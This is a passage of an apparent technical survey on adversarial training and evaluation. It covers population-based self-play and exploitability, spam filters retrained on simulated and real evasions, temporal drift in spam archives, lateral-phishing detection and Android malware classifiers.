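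The same reasoning works in any game with a finite number of strategies where one side's gain is the other's loss. If an exact best response gains anything, it must be new to the population. If neither side can gain, the two mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game. The process must eventually reach such an equilibrium because there are only finitely many strategies to add.

This argument fails if training misses a best response. Suppose the training procedure in the example never discovers Scissors. The process then stops with Rock and Paper in the population and all the weight on Paper. Everything the developers can measure suggests that Paper is unbeatable, but an opponent who plays Scissors will win every game.

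New strategies are hard to discover in StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Flying units might be a better strategy, but the agent will do worse at first if it doesn't know how to use them, so ordinary trial and error discourages it from building them. This is why Vinyals and colleagues relied so heavily on human games. Even an agent that could find every best response would have far too many strategies to try.

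Spam raises both problems and also doesn't quite fit the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss. In the model by Dalvi and colleagues, each alteration reduces the spammer's gain without benefiting the filter's developers.

### Exploitability

In each of these methods, what matters is how much an opponent could still gain with a best response. This is the strategy's exploitability. For a strategy x,

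exploitability(x) = [the maximum of u(a, x) over every opponent strategy a] − v

where u(a, x) is the opponent's average payoff and v is what the opponent would get at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. A player who always plays Rock has an exploitability of 1. One who plays Rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because Paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. The even mixture has an exploitability of 0.

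The maximum corresponds to W(t), the evasion rate of the worst possible adversary. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses two poker games, Kuhn and Leduc, that are small enough for the maximum to be calculated exactly. In larger games, researchers usually freeze the strategy and train a new opponent against it. As with W(t), this gives only a lower bound, because an opponent with more training might win more often.

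### Later comparisons

*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to train small drones to chase or evade each other. One used only the latest opponent, and another sampled evenly from a population of learned and scripted opponents. The third mixed even and prioritised sampling, with 70% of the probability spread evenly and 30% following AlphaStar's default weighting with p = 2. For the invented spam archive, the mixed method would give the newest adversary about 24% of the training.

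After 13 generations, the researchers tested each method's drones against those from the other two, in both roles. They scored each method by its win rate in its worse role, averaged over three training runs. Mixed sampling scored 0.59, even sampling 0.40 and latest-opponent training 0.27. These scores exaggerate the differences somewhat, since the best method's drones never faced each other. When all three methods' pursuers chased the same evaders, those trained with mixed sampling still caught the most.

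Results against scripted evaders were less consistent. Mixed sampling did best against an evader that reacts to the pursuer, which the researchers kept out of training but used when choosing the sampling settings. Sampling evenly did better against drones that followed fixed paths or hovered, mainly because the pursuers trained with mixed sampling were worse at catching the hovering drone, even though it had been in the training population all along. The sampler gave the hovering, circling and figure-eight drones a single shared score, so success against the moving ones could reduce practice on the hovering one. Giving the hovering drone its own entry in the sampler fixed the problem in three further runs.

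The same could happen to a spam archive that groups attacks into families. If the filter catches most of a family, a prioritised sampler will rarely draw from that family, even if one attack in it gets through every time.

In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also trained drones to pursue and evade. With plain self-play, the evaders' performance eventually collapsed, and the pursuers kept them in view more than 90% of the time. With prioritised sampling, the final pursuer kept every past evader in view more than 82% of the time. However, *AgilePE* also reports that its agents became slightly more vulnerable to simple scripted opponents. That would be an example of training improving performance against the archive and worsening it against other opponents. The evidence is weak, though, because the paper describes its sampling rule in two conflicting ways and its text contradicts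 its tables on the scripted tests.

One remedy is to add scripted opponents to the league. Murgoci and colleagues did this for poker, using scripted players that were, for example, too aggressive or too cautious. They also gave the agent a memory of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc poker, the agent won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand against the scripted players from training, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained only in a league. It also did better against scripted players that were not in its training.

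Most of the gain seems to have come from the memory, since switching it off cut the agent's winnings by about half, close to the level of the league-only agent. In Kuhn poker, the agent's average winnings against unfamiliar scripted players hardly rose during training, although the researchers argue that the average doesn't reflect its progress against players from whom there was little to win.

The league-only agent may still have done what its training was meant to achieve. Equilibrium play protects against the best opponents, but it wins less against weak ones than it could. Spam filter developers may face a similar choice between catching as much of today's spam as possible and limiting what a skilled attacker could get through.

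### A tenfold advantage that disappeared

Jiang tested exploitability directly, using simulated swarms of 25 drones that tried to reach a defended target. One swarm trained with PSRO against evolving defenders, and the other trained against a fixed scripted defence. Jiang then froze each swarm and trained a new defender against it from scratch. At first, the PSRO swarm appeared to be about a tenth as exploitable as the other.

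The cause was the reward, which penalised drones for being within the defenders' detection range, even where no weapon could reach them, and gave them nothing for completing the mission. The drones also received no information about where the target was. Both swarms had learned to stay away from the target, and the tenfold difference came from slightly different ways of hiding.

Jiang corrected these faults and repeated the test. The new defender's average reward was 0.24 against the PSRO swarm and −0.39 against the swarm trained against the scripted defence, where a lower reward means a less exploitable swarm. The standard deviations were 0.31 and 1.08 over 20 games each, so the test couldn't distinguish the two swarms. If anything, the second now did better.

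This doesn't show that PSRO has no advantage. The swarms and the defenders that tested them were trained only briefly, and the PSRO swarm also had to learn to follow many different priorities, such as speed or survival. Even with the corrected reward, it completed the mission in at most 1% of games, compared with 23–35% for the other swarm. A swarm trained on varying priorities without PSRO did almost as badly, so PSRO may not have been the main problem. A simple hand-written controller that steered towards the target succeeded every time.

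A spam filter can similarly reduce its evasion rate to zero, even against well-trained attackers, by blocking every message, but it would also block all legitimate mail. An evasion rate is of little use unless developers also report how much legitimate mail the filter blocks.

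## Spam filters retrained on simulated evasions

If developers can write a program that alters spam the way a spammer would, they can train a spam filter on as many simulated attacks as they like without waiting to collect real ones. What the filter learns then depends on how closely the program's alterations match those of real spammers.

Dalvi and colleagues wrote an early program of this kind, treating spam filtering as a game in which both sides weigh gains against losses. The filter gained 1 point for each message it classified correctly and lost 1 for each spam message it let through. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the experiment. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost points for every change made to a message.

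The payoffs determine how high the odds of spam must be before the filter should block a message. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the odds must be better than (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, they must be better than about 500 to 1.

### The cheapest disguise

Their naive Bayes filter starts from how common spam is overall and adds a number for each word:

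LO(word) = log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

This is positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail. A message's gap is the amount by which its total exceeds the filter's threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap:

minimise the sum of Wᵢ, such that the sum of Δᵢ ≥ gap

Here Wᵢ is the number of points the spammer loses by making change i, and Δᵢ is how much that change lowers the total. The spammer makes these changes only if the combined loss is less than the 20 points to be gained.

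If every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer adds the most innocent-looking words first. With unequal penalties, the best combination is harder to find. Suppose the message's total must fall by 5 to pass the filter. One change lowers it by 4 for a penalty of 2 points, and two others lower it by 2.5 each for a penalty of 1.5 points each. The first change gives the largest reduction per penalty point, but the total must still fall by 1, so the spammer also needs one of the others, which brings the penalty to 3.5. Using the other two together achieves the full reduction for a penalty of 3.

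### The filter's reply

The developers know how this spammer works, so they can run the procedure backwards. When a message x′ arrives, the new filter calculates how likely a spammer would be to send it:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = [the sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the spammer would turn into x′] + [P(x′ | spam), if the spammer would send x′ unaltered]

The rest of the naive Bayes calculation stays the same. The second term is zero if the old filter would have blocked x′ and the spammer had a disguise worth using, because the spammer would then have used it.

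Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages.

| What the spammer did | Standard filter | Filter that expects disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Added up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
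| Added up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam raised the standard filter's evasion rate from 20% to 100%, while the new filter's rate under the same attack was 19%. Replacing words with synonyms raised the standard filter's rate by less, but the new filter also reversed less of that increase.

The new filter blocked at most one legitimate message in these tests, compared with two for the standard filter. Dalvi and colleagues attribute this to the assumption built into the filter that spam will be disguised, which leads it to let through some legitimate messages that look like spam. By the same formula, it would also let through the original, undisguised spam from senders who could have disguised it but didn't. The tests included no such senders, so they could not reveal this weakness.

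The test spammer behaved exactly as the filter's designers had assumed. It also disguised its messages to evade the standard filter, so its success rate against the new one measures only how well the new filter handles an adversary it was designed for. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) makes a similar criticism, that this adversary does not respond optimally to the improved filter.

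In a further experiment with added words, Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes imitation of the latest filter and chose words to fool it, and then the filter adapted. The two sides never stabilized, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

Each round's model learned only from that round's messages, so the spammer could reuse old evasions. Suppose a spammer adds "linguistics" in round one. The word is now common in spam, so the next model no longer treats it as a sign of legitimate mail, and the spammer switches to "syntax". Once spam no longer contains "linguistics", the model trained on those messages treats it as a sign of legitimate mail again, and the spammer goes back to it. Training on an archive of earlier messages should prevent this cycling.

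### Keeping every evasion

*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) proposed a retraining loop that stores every simulated evasion. It works with any type of filter and any procedure for altering spam. The paper calls this procedure an oracle, and it has much the same role as the oracle in PSRO.

1. Start with the ordinary training data and an empty store for each spam message.
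2. Train a filter on the original data together with everything in the stores.
3. Take each original spam message and have the oracle alter it to get past the current filter.
4. Add the altered message to that message's store, unless it is already there.
5. If step 4 added nothing new for any message, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The loop never adds the same message twice, so it must eventually stop if the number of possible messages is finite. In the experiments, it stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

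Retraining was already common, but Li and Vorobeychik argue that the usual versions offer little protection. Some developers periodically collect new spam and retrain, but this requires labelling many messages, and spammers quickly adapt again. Others generate a batch of altered messages and retrain once, but spammers can then adapt to the retrained filter. The loop instead computes new evasions against every new filter.

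Suppose a filter gives "pill" a weight of 3, "free" a weight of 2 and "meeting" a weight of −2, ignores all other words, and flags any message that scores 2 or more. A spam message contains "pill" and "free", so it scores 5. The simulated spammer may add or remove any of the three words, but the message must keep at least one of "pill" and "free", or it would no longer sell anything.

Removing "pill" leaves a score of 2, which is still too high. Adding "meeting" to the full message gives 3. But removing "pill" and adding "meeting" gives 2 − 2 = 0, so the message gets through. (Removing "free" and adding "meeting" would also work, with a score of 1, but this spammer prefers the lower score.)

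The developers store the message with "free" and "meeting" and retrain. The new filter gives "free" a weight of 3 and "meeting" a weight of 0, and "pill" stays at 3. The stored message now scores 3, and so does the message with "pill" and "meeting", which the developers never stored. Every message this spammer could send includes a word worth at least 3 and nothing that lowers the score, so the oracle finds no message that evades the filter and the loop stops.

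The new weights could also block more legitimate mail. A colleague's message asking "Are you free for a meeting?" would have scored 0 with the first filter and scores 3 with the second. Real training data would probably contain enough messages like that to push the weights back, and the filter might then have to let some of the spam through.

### What the loop guarantees

Ordinary training minimises a filter's loss, which measures how badly it classifies the training messages, plus a penalty for complexity. Li and colleagues want to minimise what they call adversarial risk, in which the spammer alters every spam message before the filter sees it:

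A = [loss on legitimate messages] + [loss on the altered version of each spam message] + [complexity penalty]

This is hard to minimise directly, because each change to the filter also changes how the spammer alters the messages. Li and colleagues prove that when the loop stops,

the lowest A that any filter of this type could reach ≤ R

where R is the final filter's loss on all its training data, including the stored evasions, plus the same complexity penalty.

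The proof relies on the store already containing, when the loop stops, the oracle's evasion of every spam message against the final filter. R therefore includes the loss on each of those evasions, plus the losses on the original spam and on evasions from earlier rounds. Losses are never negative, so dropping these extra terms can't raise the total. The remaining total is A for the final filter, which is at least the lowest A any filter could reach. R is therefore at least that lowest A too.

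An intermediate step in this argument is more useful to developers than the stated result, because it puts an upper bound on the risk of the filter they actually have. Suppose the loss counts errors, and the final filter makes 12 errors on everything it trained on. If the simulated spammer then altered every spam message in the training data, the filter would make at most 12 errors. It could make far fewer, because some of the 12 may be on old evasions that the spammer would no longer use.

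This is a stronger result than a low archive evasion rate, which can be low even when the newest adversary succeeds. The loop avoids that problem by summing losses without diluting the newest ones, and by stopping only when the oracle produces no new evasions of the current filter.

The spammer may still be getting through at that point. If the filter can't catch a stored evasion without also blocking legitimate mail, the oracle may return that evasion every time. The loop then stops, and the failure appears in R as a training error.

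The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The loop must run until it stops by itself, not for a fixed number of rounds.
- The developers must keep every stored evasion at full weight. Li and colleagues note that the guarantee disappears if developers remove or reweight stored evasions to restore the original balance of spam and legitimate mail. Limiting the size of the archive had the same effect on the guarantee for MaxSolve.
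- The oracle must return the spammer's best evasion, and there must be only one.
- The result concerns the messages in the training data. Developers care about future messages, for which the training data are only a sample.

### Modelling the spammer's costs

To find the best evasion, the oracle needs some account of what the spammer wants. The simulated spammer of Li and colleagues tries to look as innocent as possible while changing the message as little as possible. If f(x) is the filter's score, with positive scores for spam, and c(x, x₀) is the cost of changing the original message x₀ into x, the spammer minimises

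min{0, f(x)} + c(x, x₀)

The first part is 0 for any message that the filter still flags, so the spammer gains nothing from a disguise that fails. Once a message gets through, a lower score is still better, so the spammer will make further changes if they lower the score by more than they cost.

Li and Vorobeychik also describe a spammer who can change a message only up to a fixed limit. This spammer makes the smallest change that gets the message through, without trying to make it look more innocent than that, and sends the original if even that change exceeds the limit. The spammer in the model by Dalvi and colleagues works in nearly the same way. Against the first filter in the invented example, a spammer limited to two edits would have no preference between keeping "pill" and keeping "free", while one who also wants a low score would keep "free".

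A computer can find the best evasion exactly if the filter adds up weights on continuous features, such as word frequencies, and the cost function is suitable. For many other combinations of filter and cost function, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. In those cases, Li and colleagues use a simpler search. It picks a feature at random, changes it in whatever way most helps the spammer, and repeats until the improvements become very small. If the filter still flags the result, the search returns the original message.

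Such a search can get stuck on a mediocre disguise, where no single change helps but a combination of changes would. In the invented example, "pill" and "free" together score 5. Either edit alone leaves the message flagged, so a search that accepted only edits that got the message through would stop at once. Searching for a lower score avoids this problem, since each edit lowers the score. With a more complicated filter, even a search guided by the score can get stuck.

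A weak search makes the loop stop too early. The oracle finds no new evasions and R is low, but a spammer who searches better still gets through. The same thing happened in the rock-paper-scissors version of PSRO when training never discovered Scissors.

Li and colleagues reduce this risk by starting the search from many random points and keeping the best result. They also prove a weaker guarantee. Let B be the number of spam messages in the training data and q the probability that the search misses the best evasion of a message. With probability at least 1 − p, the lowest possible adversarial risk, counted in errors, is at most R + δ, where

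δ = Bq + [√(log² p − 8Bq log p) − log p] / 2

For example, if there are 1,000 spam messages, the search misses the best evasion 1% of the time, and p is 5%, then δ is about 19. The search would miss the best evasion for ten messages on average, and the other nine are a margin in case it misses more than average.

In their experiments, q fell quickly towards zero as they added starting points. But q measures only how often the search fails to solve the problem the developers wrote down. A perfect search would bring q to zero even if real spammers had quite different goals or could make changes that the model leaves out.

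### Results on spam

Li and colleagues tested spam filters on the Enron dataset, a standard collection of email. They first compared the retraining loop with an earlier method that calculates the best filter directly by solving one very large optimisation problem. With 30 features, each recording whether a word was present, the retrained filters did nearly as well and took far less time. The loop also worked with 2,000 features, while the direct method can't handle many more than 30.

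The tests used 2,000 word frequencies as features and covered three types of filter: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both add up weighted features, and a neural network. The penalty on the simulated spammer for changing a message varied between tests. When the penalty was low, the ordinary filters did much worse, particularly the two that add up weights. The retrained filters did about equally well at every penalty tested, both in the share of spam they caught and in the share of flagged messages that were spam.

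The results could not stay steady if changes cost nothing, because a spammer could then turn any message into an exact copy of a legitimate one, and no filter could tell them apart. The steady results therefore depend on the range of costs, on how well the simulated spammer searched, or on both.

In further tests, the spammer had a fixed limit on changes and could query the filter only 30 or 40 times. Li and colleagues report similar results for these attacks with a neural network, naive Bayes and another type of support vector machine.

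They also checked whether retraining makes classifiers worse when nobody is attacking. It never did so significantly, but they report this result for images of handwritten digits, not for email. When email was under attack, most of what the retrained filters flagged was still spam, so they probably weren't blocking large amounts of legitimate mail.

### Edits that the developers left out

The invented filter catches every message its simulated spammer could send. But a real spammer changes "free" to "fr3e", which readers still understand. The filter has no weight for that string, so a message with "fr3e" as its only sales word scores 0 and gets through.

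R is still low and the proof is still correct, but the guarantee covers only the edits the oracle could make. It could add and remove three words, but it could not respell "free" as "fr3e".

Storing the new message and retraining wouldn't help either. The filter can't distinguish the message from one that contains none of the three words, and most legitimate mail contains none of them. It could catch the misspelling only by flagging all of that mail too. The developers have to change which features the filter measures, because the retraining loop never changes them.

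Li and Vorobeychik studied this kind of substitution in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, before they developed the retraining loop. Most earlier models measured a spammer's effort by the number of features changed. Replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, because one word disappears and another appears, even though the meaning stays the same. Li and Vorobeychik grouped words with similar meanings or spellings and treated swaps within a group as requiring no effort. On the Enron data, this greatly reduced the effort needed to get past a filter, so a model that ignores such swaps underestimates how often a spammer can evade the filter.

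Their simplest remedy is to give each group of spellings a single feature. If "free", "fr3e" and "frre" share a weight of 3, the misspelling no longer helps the spammer. But someone has to decide which spellings belong in a group. A group that allowed up to two character changes would leave out "f-r-e-e", which adds three hyphens.

They also found that filters facing evasion need more features than usual. Developers often keep only the most informative words, because a filter with too many may learn chance patterns in its training data, but a spammer can then freely use the words the filter ignores. In tests with between 5 and 1,000 words, the number that gave the fewest errors was larger when a spammer was altering the messages.

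### When the real attacker differs from the model

Li and colleagues tested retrained filters against spammers whose penalty for altering a message differed from the one assumed in training. In one test, they trained filters on the assumption that the penalty rises exponentially with the size of the change, then attacked them with spammers whose penalty rose more slowly, with the square of the change. In another, spammers could swap similar words with little penalty, which the researchers had not assumed in training. The researchers conclude that the retrained filters are robust to such mistakes.

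The invented example suggests why, since its final filter flags every message that contains "pill" or "free", whether the developers set the spammer's penalty for an edit at one point or half a point. Misjudging a penalty matters much less than leaving out an edit that spammers can make. These tests don't show how the filter would do against a spelling it had never seen, because even the spammer who exchanged similar words was choosing among features that the filter measured.

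People are a harder test than simulated attackers because their possible edits aren't specified in advance. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people online to get spam past a naive Bayes filter that used 500 words as features. In each task, participants had 20 attempts to edit one of ten spam or phishing emails. They saw after each attempt whether the email had got through, and they earned more for staying close to the original.

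Changes to the characters in a word made up more than 45% of participants' edits, and synonyms less than 3%. Some of the character changes may have been accidental, since many ordinary words differ by only a letter or two. But more than 22% of the two-character changes produced a string that isn't in the dictionary, so many participants were probably misspelling words on purpose. An oracle that only replaced words with synonyms, as in one of the tests by Dalvi and colleagues, would not have produced most of these edits.

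Ke and colleagues then built a computer model of how the participants edited messages. Li and colleagues used this model as the oracle in their loop, and the retrained filter caught considerably more of the participants' actual submissions than an ordinary filter did. They also found that people were much less effective than the automated spammers in their other tests, and suggested that tests with automated attacks may overstate the danger in many settings.

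This is the closest these experiments come to a test against real attackers, but the test is fairly easy. The computer model came from the same experiment as the submissions, so the filter had trained on an imitation of the people it then faced. Those people had also written their messages to get past a different filter. They did not get 20 attempts at the retrained one, which would have made them fresh attackers. They also weren't professional spammers, who have more time and can share what works.

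Another result from the same experiment suggests that unpredictability can help. For some participants, the filter reversed 10% of its decisions at random, and it blocked 82% of submissions, compared with 77% without the reversals. If people had behaved the same way in both versions, the reversals would have lowered the share blocked to about 72%, so the randomness must have made it harder to learn what the filter would block. But reversing decisions like this would be unacceptable in practice because the filter would also block about a tenth of legitimate mail.

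Roussillon and Loiseau, in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, use randomness more selectively. They also drop the assumption that developers know exactly what the attacker wants. Dalvi and colleagues had admitted that this assumption was unlikely to hold in practice, and Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls this kind of shared knowledge unrealistic in security. In Roussillon and Loiseau's game, the developers know only the possible types of attacker and how likely each one is.

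With one type of attacker, their solution blocks a message v with probability

π(v) = (u(v) − G) / (u(v) + d(v)), or 0 if this is negative

where u(v) is what the attacker gains if the message gets through, d(v) is what the attacker loses if the filter blocks it, and G is the most that the developers will let an attacker earn on average. If u is 10, d is 5 and G is 1, the filter blocks the message 60% of the time, and the attacker earns 10 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.6 = 1. With several types, the filter uses the highest of their blocking probabilities. A lower G means less profit for attackers but more legitimate mail blocked.

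The rule covers every combination of features, including ones that nobody has sent before, so it doesn't rely on a search for evasions. But the developers still have to set a value to the spammer for each combination. In the invented filter, a message with "fr3e" has the same features as a message that sells nothing. The developers would presumably give that combination a low value, and the rule would then rarely or never block it.

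## Filters retrained on dated records of real attacks

Real spam includes edits that the programmers of a simulated spammer may miss, such as "fr3e" for "free". Developers can therefore retrain a filter on a dated archive of real attacks. A new attack is then one that arrived after those in the training data.

### Random splits and splits by date

To test the filter, developers have to keep some attacks out of training. In machine learning, they often pick these at random. With an archive of attacks, a random choice makes the filter look better than it is, because the training data will include attacks from the same weeks as the test data, and often from the same campaigns.

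Suppose spammers introduce one new trick a month for ten months and send 1,000 messages with each. As in the earlier invented example, the filter misses 5% of messages that use a trick from its training data and 60% of the others. If the developers shuffle all 10,000 messages and hold back 2,000 for testing, every trick will almost certainly appear in the training data, so the filter will miss about 5% of the test messages. If they train on the first eight months and test on the last two, it will miss 60%, as it would have in actual use.

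Real attackers don't change everything at once. If a quarter of next month's spam used a new trick, and the filter missed 60% of that spam and 5% of the rest, it would miss about 19% overall. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) cites an estimate that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. However, a phishing email can differ from the previous day's without using a new trick. The paper also states that 30% of the Windows malware released each day may belong to unknown families.

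In *Approaches to adversarial drift* (2013), Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues studied how time affects malware detection. According to course slides by Baqazi, they split a collection of programs at mid-April, with 60,000 malicious ones in each period, and trained classifiers that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless programs. They concluded that tests should follow the order in which programs appeared rather than use cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data at random.

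A split by date still doesn't supply fresh attackers, because the people who sent the later attacks had never encountered the filter under test.

### Drift with and without an adversary

Researchers call changes in the data over time "drift", and some drift has causes unrelated to filters. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, studied the mail of two people, one over 8 months and the other over 11. In one mailbox, spam dropped abruptly after the shutdown of McColo, a company that hosted spammers' servers. The same person's legitimate mail also changed when they subscribed to several newsletters partway through. These newsletters made up 26 of the 60 legitimate messages that one version of the filter misclassified.

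Drift is adversarial when attackers change their behaviour because of the filter. Cavallaro (2023) told a security conference that attackers respond immediately to new detection systems. Some attackers only want to evade the current filter. Baqazi notes in slides that others want to make later evasion easier, for example by sending messages that will mislead the next filter when developers train it on them.

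If drift has nothing to do with the filter, its past speed is a reasonable guide to its future speed. But adversarial drift may speed up when the filter improves, because attackers whose old messages no longer get through have more reason to change them. A test on old records can't show this, since the recorded messages stay the same however good the filter is.

It is also hard to tell from a record why attackers changed. Martins da Cruz and Cormack found that a filter using only message headers, which record how an email was sent, did almost as well as one using whole messages, while a filter using only the body did much worse. They suggest that spammers keep rewriting the text to get past filters, while the networks of computers that send it change less. That would make the drift in the text adversarial, but they didn't test this.

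### Spam from 2000 to 2016

*Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Oregon, used a much longer record. The spam came from an archive Bruce Guenter collected at decoy addresses. All the legitimate mail, about 19,000 messages, came from the Enron dataset. The filters added up weights for words, pairs of words, and the hour and weekday of arrival.

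A filter trained on spam from 2000 became much less accurate after 2001. Filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 or 2015 were fairly accurate on every year, and one trained on samples from all the years did better still. This is weak evidence for keeping old spam, because the all-years filter was tested on spam from the same years it had trained on. A random split has the same weakness. A better test would train one filter on spam from 2000 to 2009 and another on spam from 2009 alone, then compare them on spam from 2010.

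The words that identified spam changed. "Viagra", "free" and "money" had large weights in 2000 and 2001. By 2015 and 2016, the strongest signs included the name of a Japanese character encoding and "ru", probably from Russian web addresses. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda suggests that spammers were using new encodings to evade filters, but acknowledges that the encodings may stand out only because the Enron messages date from 2000 and 2001, when legitimate mail rarely used them.

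Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained a filter on recent spam and months-old legitimate mail, then tested it on recent mail of both kinds. It caught nearly all the spam but also flagged a lot of legitimate mail, because it had learned to recognise new messages instead of spam. It relied on clues such as server names, software versions and the clock change for daylight saving. It did worse than a filter trained on old mail of both kinds, although its training data were more recent on average.

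Deleting the explicit dates made no measurable difference. To find other clues to a message's age, the researchers trained the filter to tell old messages from new ones and looked at which features it used. Once they had removed those features, training on old spam and new legitimate mail worked nearly as well as training on new mail of both kinds.

In the Oregon tests, a filter could have used the same shortcut and scored well against spam from 2010 by treating anything that looked recent as spam, because the legitimate mail in the test was as old as the legitimate mail in training. A filter trained on spam from 2000 had little chance to learn this, which may explain why it was the one that did badly on later years. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda offers two other explanations, which the tests can't separate from this one or from each other: there was little spam from 2000 to train on, and spam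 changed a lot afterwards.

### What keeping old mail adds

The thesis also simulated a spammer who adapts. It divided mail from all the years into ten batches. In each round, the spammer knew the current filter completely and altered the spam in the next batch to evade it. Each word change used between 1 and 3 points, chosen at random, and the spammer usually had 10, 15 or 20 points per message. The next filter then trained on the altered batch, the original batch or both, with or without the earlier batches. The thesis compared filters at the same rate of blocking legitimate mail, either 3% or 5%.

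When the spammer removed words, filters trained on all the altered batches so far did best, and adding the originals made little difference. Of the filters trained only on the originals, the one that kept every batch gradually got worse, and the one that discarded earlier batches did poorly throughout. When the spammer added words, all the filters that kept earlier batches did about equally well, whether or not those batches contained altered spam, and the filters that discarded them did poorly. In that case, the benefit seems to have come from having more data rather than from the archived attacks.

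These scores are more informative than an evasion rate measured on archived attacks, because each one measures an attack aimed at the newest filter. But the attacks all came from the same simulated spammer, so they never tested the filters on an unfamiliar kind of change.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack found that old messages could also help with real mail. A filter that kept its old messages while adding new spam and legitimate mail did better than one that was never updated. Adding only spam made the filter worse at recognising legitimate mail, and adding only legitimate mail made it worse at catching spam.

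The age of the training data made little measured difference in that mailbox, however. The researchers measured how often the filter would rate a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message. This rate rose from about 0.015% with recent training data to 0.025% with data about ten months old, but the uncertainty in each figure was larger than the difference. They warn that endless updating may eventually fit a filter too closely to its training data.

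### Phishing from hijacked accounts

*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) tested a detector on attacks later than those in its training data and on organisations it had not trained on. In lateral phishing, an attacker takes over an employee's email account and uses it to send phishing emails, often to colleagues, who have reason to trust the sender. The dataset contained 113 million emails from 92 organisations, all sent in 2018.

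The researchers first trained the detector on emails sent to 52 organisations between April and June. They then tested it on emails from July to October, from the same 52 organisations and 40 others. At the end of each month, they retrained it on all the phishing that users had reported or the detector had found so far. They also added the detector's false alarms to its examples of harmless mail. They left its features and settings unchanged.

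The detector relied mostly on how rare an email's links were and how many people received it. In the training period, 95% of the hijacked accounts sent phishing emails to at least 25 people. The results below count all emails with the same sender and subject as one incident.

| | April–June | July–October |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, also reported by users | 34 | 47 |
| Detected, not reported by users | 28 | 49 |
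| Missed | 8 | 14 |
| Detection rate | 88.6% | 87.3% |
| False alarms | 136 | 316 |

Ho and colleagues call an incident "known" if someone had reported it and "new" if no one had, so the 49 "new" attacks may have used familiar methods. Twelve of the 22 misses were attacks with attachments, which the detector was not designed to catch because it looks for malicious links.

The detection rate hardly fell in the later period, and it was 91.0% for the 40 new organisations alone. This is good evidence that the detector worked on later attacks from people who had not adapted to it. It's not clear how much the monthly retraining helped, because the researchers didn't report results for a detector that wasn't retrained.

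As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, the rate is probably too high because nobody can count attacks that neither users nor detectors noticed. Incidents that users reported give a more independent check. The detector caught 34 of 40 in the first period (85%) and 47 of 61 in the second (77%). With so few incidents, the drop could easily be due to chance or to a larger share of attacks with attachments.

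Attacks that fool both the detector and the recipients are also missing from the next month's training data, even if the developers keep every attack they find. Simulated evasions avoid this problem because the developers know which messages got through.

Ho and colleagues don't claim that the detector would withstand deliberate evasion. An attacker could write to fewer people, but that would reduce the chance of success. In the study's data, attackers reached an average of 542 employees for each further account they compromised. At that rate, someone who wrote to 20 employees from each hijacked account would need about 27 accounts to compromise one more. But because the detector counts the recipients of each email separately, the attacker could send many emails to a few people each. The tests used past emails, so no attacker in the study had to try this.

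### Twelve years of Android malware

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) measured ordinary drift and deliberate evasion in the same experiment. It used Android apps dated between 2008 and 2020, including about 41,000 malicious ones run on real phones and 29,000 run on software that emulates a phone. Seven types of classifier used either static features, such as the permissions an app requests, or dynamic features, which are counts of the system calls an app makes while running.

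The study compared three main ways of training and testing a classifier. The first used different apps from the same year for training and testing. The second trained the classifier on a single year and tested it on other years without updating it. The third trained it on all the data up to a given year and tested it on later years. An additional comparison used only the three most recent years.

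To simulate evasion, the researchers trained a simple stand-in model on the same data and calculated which changes to an app's features would most increase the model's error. They changed up to nine static features per app, rounded the results to allowed values, and tested whether the altered features also fooled the seven classifiers. None of the classifiers had trained on altered examples. Attack success is the share of all correct verdicts, on malware and benign apps alike, that the changes reversed, whereas an evasion rate would count only malware. All figures are percentages.

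| Features | Accuracy, no updates | Accuracy, all past data | Accuracy, last three years | Attack success, no updates | Attack success, all past data | Attack success, last three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | 80.7 | 82.7 | 80.7 | 22.2 | 25.6 | 29.8 |
| Static, phone | 86.1 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 18.2 | 23.6 | 27.8 |
| Dynamic, emulator | 74.3 | 60.5 | 63.4 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
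| Dynamic, phone | 78.2 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

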